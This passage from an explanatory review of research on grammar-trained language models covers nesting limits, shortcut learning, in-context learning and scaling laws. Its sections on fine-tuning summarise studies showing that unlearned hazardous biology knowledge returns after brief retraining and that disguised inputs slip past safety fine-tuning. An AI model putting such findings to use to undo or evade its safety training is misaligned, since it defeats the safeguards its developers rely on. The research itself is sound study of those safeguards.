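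More recent tests still find a depth limit, but a higher one. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) gave models yes-or-no logic problems that required chains of deductions. Most models' accuracy fell sharply beyond depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed accurate until about depth 12 and was close to guessing at depth 22, while GPT-5.5 stayed accurate up to depth 16 and then declined. The inputs also grew longer with depth, but they stayed well within the models' length limits. These problems test chains of reasoning, not nested sentences, so they are only indirect evidence about grammar.

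Li, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs*, tested nesting more directly by asking models to write programs in an unfamiliar language whose grammar was in the prompt. For one model, Mimo-V2-flash, 42% of the programs were grammatical when the maximum nesting depth was 2, but only 10% were when it was 20. Deeper programs also tend to be longer, so length may explain part of the drop. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) finds that performance drops sharply from context-free to context-sensitive tasks, and that long step-by-step reasoning helps.

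### Shortcuts in nested calculations

Step-by-step reasoning doesn't guarantee that a network learns the right rule. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained six-layer transformers to evaluate nested expressions such as add(square(2), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. The networks wrote out every step, including the values that inner expressions returned. Some could read everything written so far, while others, called recursive models, solved each inner expression in a separate context and passed back only the answer.

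Both the full-context and recursive models were nearly perfect on new problems whose written steps took up to 595 tokens, the maximum in training. When the steps were 25–50% longer than that, the full-context model was right 24.5% of the time and the recursive model 99.3%. Beyond five times the maximum, the scores were 9.7% and 76.4%. The full-context model also got steadily worse on deeper problems, while the recursive model, which handles a deep problem mostly as a series of small ones like those in its training data, remained accurate.

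Yang and colleagues planted shortcuts in the training data to find out what the full-context networks had learned. In one case, an inner calculation returned a digit z, and the network had to find the last digit of z⁴ + y. In training, y always had the value that made the answer equal to z. If z is 3, for example, z⁴ is 81, which ends in 1, so y is 2 and the answer is 3. A network could get every training problem right by copying z.

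When the researchers chose y at random, the full-context network was right only 7% of the time and answered z 93% of the time. The recursive model, which sees z⁴ but not z at the final step, was right 87% of the time. Yang and colleagues attribute the copying to a preference for simple rules. Copying is simpler than calculating, and no training example contradicts it. The experiment doesn't measure how common such shortcuts are in ordinary training data, where nobody has planted them. The recursive method also needs training examples that mark where each inner problem begins and ends, and ordinary text has no such marks.

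### Two rules that fit the same sentences

English questions pose a similar problem, but it is less obvious which rule is simpler. The debate over the poverty of the stimulus compared a hierarchical rule, which moves the main clause's auxiliary to the front, with a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary. *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) tested which rule neural networks learn when the training data fit both.

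They generated sentences from a small context-free grammar with a 75-word vocabulary. A final token told the network either to copy the sentence or to turn it into a question. In training, no question had a relative clause attached to its subject, although some of the sentences to copy did. The researchers then asked for questions from sentences like this:

- Sentence: "your zebras that don't dance do chuckle"
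- Hierarchical rule: "do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?"
- Linear rule: "don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?"

The researchers looked only at the first word of each question because the networks often garbled the rest. The table shows the median, across 100 runs, of how often that word followed the hierarchical rule. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler relative of the LSTM. In these networks, attention lets the part that writes the question use information from specific input words, selected either by position alone or by both position and content.

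| Network | No attention | Attention by position | Attention by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | failed to learn the task | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

Details with no clear connection to grammar had large effects. A GRU's internal values stay within a fixed range, while one of an LSTM's values can grow without limit, which makes it easier to count words and therefore to track their linear order. When McCoy and colleagues restricted the LSTM's values in the same way, its score with position-based attention rose from 5% to 43%. Simple recurrent networks with content-based attention scored from 17% to 90%, depending on their random initial weights and the random order of the training examples.

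A second task was to change a verb from past tense to present. Here the hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with its subject, and the linear rule makes it agree with the nearest noun before it. In "my zebra by the yaks swam", the hierarchical rule gives "swims" and the linear rule gives "swim". Only networks that processed each sentence along the branches of its correct parse tree preferred the hierarchical rule on both tasks. McCoy and colleagues concluded that learning syntax as people do may require built-in syntactic structure, at least for networks that learn from text alone.

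### Longer training and a different objective

Later work with transformers weakened that conclusion. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty and colleagues, 2023) tested transformers with no built-in trees on data that fit both kinds of rule. The networks came to follow the hierarchical rule only when training continued long after their accuracy on ordinary test sentences had stopped improving. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. The effect was strongest in networks with a moderate number of layers.

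Researchers usually stop training when accuracy on held-out sentences levels off. Both rules give the same answers on those sentences, so accuracy can't show whether the network is still moving from one rule to the other. Some earlier reports that transformers prefer linear rules may therefore have come from stopping training too soon.

The training objective also affects which rule a transformer learns. In 2024, Kabir Ahuja and colleagues found that transformers trained to predict every token, including those of the original sentence, consistently learned the hierarchical rule, while those trained only to produce the output for a given sentence often did not. This is likely because predicting the original sentence also requires grammar. The next auxiliary after "your zebras that don't dance" has to be plural to agree with "zebras", so learning which words belong together helps the network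 even before it forms a question.

Ahuja and colleagues also removed parts of the trained networks and found that some of the smaller networks inside them followed hierarchical rules and others followed linear ones. A network that usually follows the hierarchical rule can therefore still contain a smaller one that follows the linear rule.

They explained the preference for hierarchy with Bayesian reasoning: as in Horning's theory, simpler grammars have a higher prior probability. Suppose a hierarchical grammar and a finite-state grammar explain the training sentences equally well, but the hierarchical one takes ten fewer bits to write down. If the prior halves with every extra bit, the hierarchical grammar is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as probable. The hierarchical grammar can be shorter because it describes a noun phrase once and reuses that description, while a finite-state grammar has to repeat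 the description for each place where a noun phrase can occur.

Transformers tended to learn the hierarchical rule on datasets for which this calculation favoured a hierarchical grammar. This correlation doesn't show that training carries out anything like the calculation, but the result is consistent with Yang and colleagues' shortcuts, where the simplest rule that fitted the data was the wrong one. If networks do tend to learn simple rules, whether they learn the hierarchical one depends on the training data as well as the architecture.

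### People and models on nested clauses

Deep nesting is hard for people too. In 2022, Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested eight transformer language models on subject-verb agreement in nested English clauses. When the inner verb directly followed its subject, as in "the keys that the man holds", the models were almost perfect and did better than people had in earlier work. With three more words between subject and verb, as in "the keys that the man near the cabinet holds", the models got the verb form wrong more often than right. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the models' handling of syntax was brittle compared with people's.

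Andrew Lampinen argued in 2024 that the comparison was unfair. The people had received instructions and substantial training on the task, while the models had to respond without any examples. When Lampinen gave large language models a short prompt with examples, containing much less material than the people's training, they consistently outperformed the people, even on more deeply nested sentences than the people had seen.

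The prompt helped even when its examples had different structures or vocabulary from the test sentences, which suggests that the examples revealed an ability the models already had instead of teaching them the pattern. If the examples did teach the pattern, the people's training may have done the same. Lampinen's reanalysis of the human data suggested that people may have been no better than chance on the hardest sentences when they started.

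## Fine-tuning, prompting and corrupted text in grammar-trained models

In Lampinen's tests, a few examples in the prompt apparently brought out an ability the models already had. A model can also keep an ability it no longer shows. This matters to developers, who usually train a language model on a huge amount of text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. Researchers have repeated these steps on a small scale with networks trained on grammars, where they know exactly what the training data contained at each stage.

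### Counting a different letter

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small GPT-style networks on PCFG strings, each with a task attached. Two tokens before the string, such as "count" and "b", name the task, and the correct answer follows the string. The five kinds of task involved either counting tokens or indexing them (finding the token at a given position). The researchers report consistent results across tasks and describe one counting experiment in detail.

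In one version of this experiment, the correct answer was the number of *a*'s in 99.9% of the counting examples in the first training stage and the number of *b*'s in the other 0.1%. The researchers then fine-tuned the network to count only *b*'s. In some runs, every fine-tuning string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so a network that could count *a*'s could get the right answer by adding 1. On a string with four *a*'s and nine *b*'s, this shortcut gives 5 instead of 9.

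The networks apparently used the shortcut. When few of the first-stage questions were about *b*'s, the fine-tuned networks did well only on strings where the shortcut worked. When 30% of those questions were about *b*'s, the networks learned to count *b*'s properly, provided that some fine-tuning strings broke the pattern.

Networks that took the shortcut soon stopped giving correct answers about *a*'s, but they could still count them, since a linear probe could read the number from their activations. When Jain and colleagues removed 5 to 15 neurons, the networks answered questions about *a*'s correctly again and got worse at the new task. The researchers had chosen the neurons whose removal helped most with counting *a*'s, so the search itself may have contributed to the recovery, but removing so few neurons could hardly have built a new skill. They conclude that fine-tuning had added a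 "wrapper", a small change on top of an ability that remained largely intact.

When retrained to count *a*'s, the fine-tuned networks that had seen many *b* questions in the first stage recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, and those that had seen few took about 3,000. A control network that had originally learned to count *b*'s instead of *a*'s needed 4,500 steps and succeeded only at the higher of two learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each update). The difference between 3,000 and 4,500 steps is modest, so for the networks that took the shortcut, the results from the probe and from removing neurons are better evidence.

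The result depends partly on the learning rate used in fine-tuning, which was 10 or 100 times lower than in the first stage, as is common in practice. When it was only 10 times lower, the probe detected less of the old ability in networks that had seen few *b* questions.

The grammar matters little here, because counting a letter doesn't require parsing. The researchers found the same pattern in transformers whose weights they compiled from a short program, without any grammar. The finding could therefore easily apply to models trained on other kinds of text, but it doesn't show how fine-tuning affects what a network has learned about nested structure.

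### From short stories to large models

To check the result on English, Jain and colleagues used TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They trained networks to write stories with features such as a plot twist, then fine-tuned them to stop using twists. Probes could still detect twists in the activations. When they retrained the networks to write twists, the loss fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control networks never reached.

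The stories themselves are weaker evidence. In one comparison, a fine-tuned network and a control that had never seen twists each produced twists in 12% of their stories before retraining. After 30 steps of retraining, the fine-tuned network produced them in 56% and the control in 31%. Nearly all the percentages in this test are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from about 16 stories. If so, the difference is between nine stories and five, and could easily be due to chance.

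A much larger model also recovered quickly after *unlearning*, which is fine-tuning that aims to remove an ability or a body of knowledge. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) reports that one unlearning method reduced the score of Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, from 64.8% to 38.9% on a test of hazardous biology knowledge. After 25 steps of further fine-tuning, the score rose to 61.0%, recovering 85% of the loss. This is probably too fast for the model to have relearned the biology from scratch, so most of the knowledge must have survived.

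How well an ability survives also depends on the method. After 100 steps, the score was 64.5% with the first method and 58.4% with the paper's proposed method. The proposed method allowed less recovery, but most of the knowledge still came back.

### Training a network to refuse

Developers also fine-tune chatbots to refuse harmful requests. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024), Jain, Lubana and colleagues built an artificial version of this in which the "requests" are meaningless strings. Each input consists of two task tokens and a string from a PCFG. Each task token stands for a substitution, such as changing every *a* to *c* and every *c* to *b*, and the network has to apply both to the string. The task tokens correspond to the verb in a real request, and the string to its object.

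Whether a real request is harmful depends on the combination of task and subject. Designing a bicycle and describing the history of bombs are harmless, but designing a bomb is not. To imitate this, the researchers divided the hidden symbols at one level of the grammar into two groups. Most tasks are safe for strings from the first group and unsafe for strings from the second, so the network needs information about the hidden symbol as well as the task. The grammar therefore matters more here than in the counting experiment.

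The network first learned the grammar and the substitutions, then learned to follow instructions. In the final stage, the researchers trained it to answer unsafe inputs with a special "null" token, meaning a refusal, and to keep answering safe ones. They compared three methods. The simplest, supervised fine-tuning, trains the network only to give the desired response. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and unlearning also make an undesired response less likely.

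All three methods separated the activations for safe and unsafe inputs, especially in the deeper layers, and DPO and unlearning separated them most. To find the cause, Jain and colleagues compared the weights in the later layers before and after this stage. The change in the weights had almost no effect on safe inputs. For unsafe inputs, it added a component in directions that the original weights hardly used. In a simplified example, suppose the original weights produce only horizontal vectors. The change adds a vertical part to the vectors for unsafe inputs and leaves the others horizontal, so later layers can easily tell them apart.

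The researchers then tested whether this change caused the refusals. They took the weights from before safety training and added the change in varying amounts. Larger amounts separated the two kinds of input more clearly and left the network's behaviour on safe inputs about the same. Adding more than the full change strengthened the refusals of networks trained with the supervised method. This intervention is better evidence than the clusters alone. Inputs disguised to get around the training produced activations much like those of safe inputs, so the change hardly affected them.

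Jain and colleagues looked for the same patterns in Meta's Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, using 500 safe and unsafe instructions in English. They compared each model with its chat version and found similar clusters and weight changes. But this comparison mixes several causes, because chat versions also learn to follow instructions and hold a conversation. In the grammar experiments, the researchers could separate these causes by fine-tuning a control network only to follow instructions. Its weights changed much less in the unused directions.

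In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in the activations of other language models controls refusal, which supports part of this account. In the grammar-trained networks, one direction accounted for about 62% of the variation among activations for unsafe inputs, compared with 12% for safe ones.

### Learning a task from examples in the prompt

A large language model can often work out a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. This ability, called in-context learning, is puzzling because these models learn mainly by predicting ordinary text, which seldom looks like a list of questions and answers. Hahn and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, attribute it to repeated structure in text, such as an article that names the capital of one country after another. A model that has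 learned to expect such repetition can continue "France Paris Japan Tokyo Peru" with "Lima".

The argument is about which explanation of the prompt is most probable. Suppose there are 30 possible answers, and a predictor initially rates a prompt as a million times more likely to be a random string than a repeated operation. Each correct answer has a probability of 1/30 if the string is random and 1 if the operation is repeated, so each example multiplies the odds in favour of repetition by 30. After four examples, the two explanations are about equally likely, and after five, repetition is 24 times as likely.

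Hahn and Goyal proved a limit on the errors of an ideal predictor that knows the exact distribution of its training text. They add up its expected errors on prompts with one example, two examples and so on up to n. Apart from a constant factor, this total is at most

R(n) + D

where D is the number of nodes in the tree that describes the task, and R(n) measures how much more complex it is to repeat an operation n times than to use it once. If R(n) stays the same as n grows, the total has a fixed limit. A limit of 20 errors, for instance, would mean that the predictor gets at most 2% of the first thousand prompts wrong.

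For an ordinary PCFG, R(n) is infinite for two or more examples, essentially because context-free rules can't generate the copying language. The theorem then guarantees nothing, so Hahn and Goyal add two features to the PCFG. Different parts of the tree can share a variable, such as the name of a country, and a part can repeat with new values. In this theory, in-context learning depends on structure that context-free grammars lack.

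Experiments tested the theory on transformers with 14 million to 85 million parameters. The training text came from small random programs that applied ten functions to 30 objects, with loops, variables and if-then conditions. The largest network became nearly perfect at applying a function that it had to infer from the prompt, and it did better than chance on every group of harder tasks. Its loss fell smoothly during training, but many of these abilities appeared suddenly.

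Removing parts of the programs gave the clearest support for the theory. Removing either loops or new variables eliminated in-context learning, while removing conditions left it about as good as before. The theorem also predicts that tasks become harder with more functions but not with more objects, and both predictions held.

The researchers also examined attention in a three-layer network. Heads in the top layer attended to earlier tokens from the same line of the program as the next token. Forcing these heads to attend only to such tokens improved the network's predictions, but the same restriction in the lower layers made them worse. So the attention pattern affects the predictions, at least in this small network. Allen-Zhu and Li couldn't establish this from their observations on cfg3.

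### Why intermediate steps help

A second theorem concerns tasks that apply two functions in succession. If the network has to give the final answer directly, the limit on its errors depends on the complexity of both functions together. If the prompt shows the intermediate result first, each step has its own limit, which depends on the complexity of only one function and is an average over all possible choices of the other. Writing the intermediate result after the answer brings no such benefit, because the network has already had to do both steps at once.

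To test this, Hahn and Goyal used two functions that never appeared in the same training program. No network could combine them directly, but even the smallest one could when it wrote the intermediate result first. Writing it afterwards helped only the larger networks.

OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, behaved similarly to the small networks when asked to reverse, shift or rearrange strings of ten letters. It did better with more examples, needed fewer of them for simpler tasks, and gained more from an intermediate step before the answer than after it. But it solved tasks with two possible labels, which were difficult for the small networks.

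The theorems don't show that a trained transformer comes close to the ideal predictor. The artificial documents also differ from English because each one repeats its own structure many times but shares no grammar or vocabulary conventions with the others, whereas most of the repeated structure in English is shared between documents.

### Choosing the simpler grammar

The examples in a prompt can fit more than one grammar. *In-Context Occam's Razor* trained a transformer on sequences from two kinds of PCFG. The simple kind produces only the pairs *ab* and *ba*, while the complex kind can also produce *aa* and *bb*. Each sequence has its own random probabilities for the pairs. The test prompts contained strings of one pair each, followed by a single *a* or *b*, and the network had to predict the next token without being told which grammar was in use.

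Either kind of grammar could have produced a prompt that contains only *ab* and *ba*, but the transformer gave probabilities close to those of the simple grammar, in which *b* always follows an opening *a*. When the complex grammar had generated the prompt, the transformer's predictions were closer to the complex grammar's probabilities.

As with Horning's learner, the absence of certain strings is informative. A prompt of about 50 tokens has room for 16 pairs with their end markers. If all sets of probabilities for the four pairs are equally likely, the chance that a complex grammar never uses *aa* or *bb* in n pairs is

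6 / ((n + 2)(n + 3))

For 16 pairs, this is 1 in 57. The simple grammar never uses them, so if both kinds of grammar were equally common in training, the simple one is 57 times as probable. A predictor that uses probabilities correctly will therefore favour the simple grammar without any extra preference for simplicity. Shorter prompts provide less evidence, and the transformer did worse on very short ones.

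Other experiments in *In-Context Occam's Razor* suggest that the preference comes from the mixture of training tasks. The researchers trained some transformers only on sequences in which each token depends on the previous three. These transformers still used the previous three tokens to make predictions when given a simpler sequence, in which each token depended only on the one before. Transformers trained on both kinds of sequence used the simpler rule for the simpler sequence.

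The experiment shows that a transformer can infer which of two familiar kinds of source produced a prompt. This is much easier than working out an unfamiliar grammar from examples. The experiment provides little evidence about nesting, because both grammars only add one pair after another and a finite-state machine could generate the same strings.

The researchers also tested GPT-4 on strings of five to seven binary digits. The examples fitted two rules: copy the first digit, or give the majority value of three other digits. GPT-4 generally followed the first rule. When the examples fitted only the majority rule, its answers agreed more with that rule. These results are consistent with a preference for simplicity in a full-scale model, but they come from 50 prompts and one pair of rules. The simple rule always used the first digit, so GPT-4 may have given extra weight to that position instead.

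### Continuing a damaged string

Prompts also contain mistakes, and a model can either correct them or continue in the same way. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this with their cfg3 grammars. They took the first 50 tokens of a valid string and gave each a 15% chance of being replaced by a random token. Since there are only three tokens, about a third of the replacements would match the original, so about five tokens changed. The model then completed the string, and its completion counted as correct if it formed a valid string with the original 50 tokens.

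Networks trained only on valid strings succeeded about 30% of the time. The researchers then trained others on data that included damaged strings, using three kinds of damage:

| Damage in the training strings | Correct completions |
|---|---|
| Random replacement of tokens | about 79% |
| Random replacement of hidden symbols just above the tokens | about 82% |
| Replacement of those hidden symbols according to a fixed pattern | about 60% |

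The networks reached roughly these levels whether 10% or all of the training strings were damaged, but only at a low temperature, a setting that makes a model choose its most probable tokens more often. If a network gives the right token a probability of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, the odds of choosing the right one are 9 to 1 at the normal temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.1, they are 9¹⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1.

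At the normal temperature, the networks mostly produced a valid continuation when the string began correctly, but always made further mistakes when the beginning was damaged. With no beginning, they produced faulty strings about as often as these occurred in training. Allen-Zhu and Li describe this behaviour as a "mode switch".

A good predictor of this training data should behave in this way. Suppose 10% of the training strings are damaged, and each token in them has a one in ten chance of being changed. The chance that a damaged string starts with 50 unchanged tokens is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. After a valid beginning of this length, the probability that the string is damaged therefore falls from 10% to less than 0.1%. After a beginning with several mistakes, the string is almost certainly damaged, so an accurate model will keep making mistakes at the same rate, and its chance of producing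 another 200 tokens without one is less than one in a billion. As with the two kinds of grammar in the previous experiment, the network uses the prompt to infer what kind of text it is continuing. The results don't show whether it has a separate internal mechanism for switching.

Allen-Zhu and Li recommend including faulty text in training. This probably makes little difference for large models, because web text already contains plenty of mistakes. Mode switching is more relevant to these models. Allen-Zhu and Li remark that Llama and GPT-3 also tend to continue faulty prompts with new mistakes at high temperatures, but give no measurements. They suggest that fine-tuning could keep a model in its correct mode. If such fine-tuning works like the wrappers in the counting experiment, the model would still be able to produce faulty text, and a little further training could bring that behavior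 back.

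## Predictions from grammars tested on natural text

In the Random Hierarchy Model (RHM), the size of the training set limits how much context a network can use. Cagnetta and Wyart conjectured in 2024 that the same holds for any text in which correlations fade with distance. The conjecture can be tested on ordinary text because it doesn't involve rules or hidden symbols.

### Characters in Shakespeare and Wikipedia

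Cagnetta and Wyart tested the conjecture on lines from Shakespeare's plays and on English Wikipedia articles, treating each character as a token. They used over a million characters and trained three-layer transformers to predict a character from the t characters before it, for several values of t.

The correlation between two characters fell roughly as the distance to the power −1.4. The sampling error falls as 1/√P, where P is the amount of text, so the correlation at distance t exceeds the sampling error once P is greater than about t^2.8, apart from a constant factor. Doubling the usable context therefore takes about seven times as much text, compared with 64 times as much in the RHM example with eight rules per symbol.

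If the conjecture is right, a network that sees only t characters should improve until the training set size P reaches about t^2.8 and then level off. The measured loss curves followed this pattern. When Cagnetta and Wyart divided P by t^2.8 and rescaled the losses to match, the curves for different values of t overlapped for both Shakespeare and Wikipedia.

The exponent 2.8 was a real prediction, because it came from counting pairs of characters, without any network. But it covered only where each curve would level off. The researchers had to read the rate of improvement before that point from the learning curves. Also, much of what a network learns from a few characters of context is probably spelling, not syntax.

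### From two properties of text to a learning curve

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, went on to predict the rate of improvement. They used tokens that are words or parts of words, as large language models do, and measured two properties of a text.

One is how much extra context helps. Let H_n be the lowest average loss that any predictor can reach if it sees the previous n tokens. H_n falls towards a limit H_∞ as n grows, and the entropy exponent γ describes how quickly:

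H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

With γ = 0.325, doubling the context removes about 20% of the difference between H_n and its limit.

The other property is how quickly correlations fade. For tokens n places apart, the researchers calculated the correlation C for every possible pair of tokens. With a vocabulary of 8,192, this gives a table of 67 million numbers. They took the table's largest singular value, which measures the strongest pattern of association in it. The correlation exponent β describes how this value falls with distance:

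strongest correlation at distance n ∝ n^(−β)

The rest of the argument follows the one for Shakespeare. With P training tokens, the sampling error is proportional to P^(−1/2). A correlation is visible if n^(−β) is larger than this, so the greatest usable distance is

n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

A model that makes good use of all the tokens within this distance has a loss close to H_n for n = n*. Putting n* into the formula for the entropy gives

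loss − H_∞ ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

The RHM is a special case. In a deep version of the example grammar, each doubling of the context reduces the excess loss by a factor of four and the correlation by a factor of eight, so γ = 2 and β = 3. The formula then gives 2/6 = 1/3, the same exponent as the original theory.

The result assumes that the model learns quickly enough to use tokens that come within range. When a token first comes within range, the model uses it imperfectly, and more data improves its predictions at that distance. If this remaining error falls as P^(−δ), the total loss falls with the smaller of the two exponents, δ and γ/(2β). If δ is smaller, the model gains access to distant tokens faster than it learns to use them, and the two properties of the text no longer determine the learning curve. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this in shallow networks and n-gram models, because the number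 of possible contexts grows exponentially with context length.

They checked the assumption with GPT-2-style networks on TinyStories, using predictions from up to 12 tokens of context. For each context length, they used only training sets at least ten times larger than the size at which correlations at that distance become visible. At every length, the loss approached its limit faster than the formula's overall rate, as the theory requires.

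### TinyStories and WikiText

The researchers applied the formula to WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and TinyStories, a collection of stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Only the WikiText-103 results therefore test the formula on human writing.

Measuring β only requires counting pairs of tokens. Counting doesn't work for γ, because a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens allows 4.5 quadrillion different contexts of just four tokens. The researchers instead trained networks on increasing amounts of text and recorded their loss at each context length. This loss can't be lower than H_n, and for short contexts it settled as the training set grew. On TinyStories, it settled at the same values for transformers of several designs, a model based on counting, and Mamba, a network without attention. This suggests that γ is a property of the text and not of the network used to measure it.

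| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted exponent γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Fitted to the 5 smallest training sets | 0.177–0.195 | 0.132–0.155 |
| Fitted to the 8 smallest | 0.173–0.185 | 0.147–0.161 |
| Fitted to the 12 smallest | 0.149–0.175 | not available |

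To get the fitted values, the researchers trained a new network on each amount of text. They adjusted the training settings each time and checked whether a larger network would do better, so that only the amount of text limited the loss. Ten times as much text reduces the loss by about 35% if the exponent is 0.185 and by about 28% if it is 0.141.

The fitted ranges overlap the predictions without any adjustment to the formula. Still, two collections are a small sample, and the WikiText prediction is imprecise. Its γ comes from only the three shortest contexts, because the loss had not settled for longer ones. The correlations in WikiText also fall in two stages, and the researchers used only the first, which covers distances up to 32 tokens.

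A more demanding test uses the separate learning curve for each context length. According to the theory, these curves should become one curve if we divide P by n^(2β) and multiply the loss by n^γ. They did so for GPT-2-style networks on both collections, and moving β outside its measured range made the match visibly worse.

LLaMA-style networks trained on TinyStories were an exception, as their curves lined up best with β between 0.6 and 0.7. Putting 0.65 into the formula would give an exponent of 0.25, but the overall loss of these networks still fell at a rate compatible with an exponent of 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy.

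Even with the largest training sets, the usable distance was only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Large language models train on trillions of tokens and can read over 100,000 at once. The formula may hold at that scale, but the exponents in the table probably won't, because the correlations in WikiText already decline at a different rate after about 32 tokens.

### Is hierarchy needed?

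The final formula has no term for grammar, so it gives the same prediction for any text with the same γ and β, whether or not a tree produced it. Grammars gave the researchers the idea that visible correlations limit usable context, and a setting in which they could calculate everything. Nested structure can make correlations fade as slowly as they do in real text, but it may not be the only cause. A text's topic, its characters' names and the tense of its verbs each persist over different distances, and a mixture of many such effects can also look like a power law.

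Hierarchy could matter more for the assumption about δ. Even if a correlation between two distant tokens is detectable, a network may not be able to learn to combine the thirty tokens between them. In the RHM it can, because each hidden symbol summarises many tokens. Real text must also have some structure that makes long contexts learnable, and phrases inside phrases are a plausible candidate. To test this, researchers could generate text without a tree but with the same two exponents as WikiText, then see whether transformers still learn at the predicted rate.

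The usable distance doesn't limit every learner either. On RHM sentences, convolutional networks had twice the transformers' exponent with the same γ and β. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that some undiscovered architecture or training method might also do better than the formula predicts on real text.

### Power laws from random walks

A learning curve that follows a power law is not by itself evidence for any of this. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) found such curves in data with no power laws. They generated a random graph with 8,192 points and about 53,000 links, then trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next point in walks that move at each step to a random neighbour of the current point.

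Each point has 13 neighbours on average. All points are about equally common, correlations fade exponentially with distance, and the next step depends only on the current point. The excess loss nevertheless fell as the amount of data to the power −0.75. The average squared error of this fit was about 24 times smaller than that of an exponential fit.

The growth of usable context can't explain this result, since a predictor needs only one token of context. The network improves by learning the roughly 107,000 possible steps more accurately. A learner that counted the steps would have an excess loss proportional to 1/P, so the transformer learned somewhat more slowly than that learner would.

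Barkeshli and colleagues then made the data more like English in stages. They trained the same kind of network on text from a model that picks each token based only on the one before it, then on text from one-layer and two-layer transformers, and finally on real web text. The table also gives the parameter exponent, which describes how the loss falls as the network grows.

| Training data | Exponent for data | Exponent for parameters |
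|---|---|---|
| Random walk on a graph | 0.75 | 1.03 |
| Pairs of English tokens | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Web text | 0.41 | 0.50 |

The exponent for data differs little between text with long-range structure and text without it. It is 0.55 when each token depends only on the previous one and 0.41 for real text, but estimates for web text alone varied by about 0.09 between networks of different sizes. The exponent for parameters differs much more, but the theory of usable context doesn't cover it.

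The value of 0.41 also appears to conflict with the values of 0.14 to 0.19 for TinyStories and WikiText, but much of the difference may come from how the researchers fitted their curves. If the loss falls from 4 to 3 and can never go below 2, the total has fallen by a quarter, but the excess over that minimum has halved. Barkeshli and colleagues estimate the lowest possible loss and subtract it, and they show that omitting this step can reduce an exponent by more than half. Cagnetta and colleagues fit both H_n and the learning curves without subtracting anything, in effect treating H_∞ as zero.

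This objection does not undermine their prediction. If the loss with P tokens equals H_n at the greatest usable distance, the formula relates the slopes of the two curves on logarithmic scales, whatever the lowest possible loss is. But an exponent measured without subtracting that lowest loss holds only for the range of the experiment. A lowest loss above zero would flatten the learning curve as the training set grows, which may partly explain why the fitted exponent for TinyStories falls from about 0.185 to 0.16 when larger training sets are included.

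The two papers therefore conflict less than they seem to. The random-walk results show that a network can follow a power law just by filling in a table, but they don't explain why the curves for different context lengths line up when rescaled with exponents measured from the text. But Barkeshli and colleagues also found that their fitted exponents, including those for language, depended on which part of the curve they used, so agreement to within 0.01 or 0.02 is weaker evidence than it seems.

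### Translations in the middle layers

Grammars have also led to predictions about what happens inside networks. When a multilingual language model reads a sentence and its translation, its activations for the two are most alike in the middle layers. Doshi and colleagues explain this with their pairs of artificial languages, which share only the upper rules of a tree. In these languages, belief propagation reaches the shared symbols halfway through its computation.

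The activations were compared using a measure called information imbalance. For a given sentence in one language, it finds the sentence with the closest activations, then checks how close the activations of the two sentences' translations are in the other language. The score is almost zero if the nearest neighbours are always the same, and about 1 if the two sets of activations are unrelated.

On languages with four levels of rules, scores from trained transformers and from belief propagation had the same U shape. OLMo-3-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, gave a similar curve for English and Polish. Translations between the artificial languages were more alike when the languages shared more levels of rules, which fits reports that related human languages have more similar activations. The U shape appeared even when a separate network learned each language, so it doesn't require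 shared weights.

More training data also made translations more alike, because a network has to learn the lower rules before it can learn the shared ones. The similarity was weaker when one language made up only a small part of the data. Earlier measurements on a real multilingual model showed the same trend for languages with little text online, but the effect was smaller. In the artificial languages, the lowest score falls by a factor of about 3 when a language's share of the data rises tenfold. In the real model, a tenfold rise in online presence goes with a drop by a factor of only about 1.6.

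All of these observations about real models came before the theory, so matching them is weaker evidence than confirming a new prediction. Doshi and colleagues derived a new prediction from their account, in which each layer on the way up adds a more abstract symbol and keeps the earlier, language-specific ones, which the network will need later to choose a token. Removing the older information should therefore make the activations for translations of the same text more alike. To remove it, they fitted a linear map for each layer that predicts its activations from those of the previous layer, then subtracted the prediction. They call the remainder the layer's novelty.

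In networks trained on grammars, this made translations more alike up to the middle layer and less alike after it. The researchers then tried it on three pretrained models, Mistral-7B, OLMo-3-7B and EuroLLM-9B, using European Parliament proceedings in English and four other languages. As predicted, novelty generally made translations more alike in the intermediate layers. Two simpler ways of removing older information worked less consistently.

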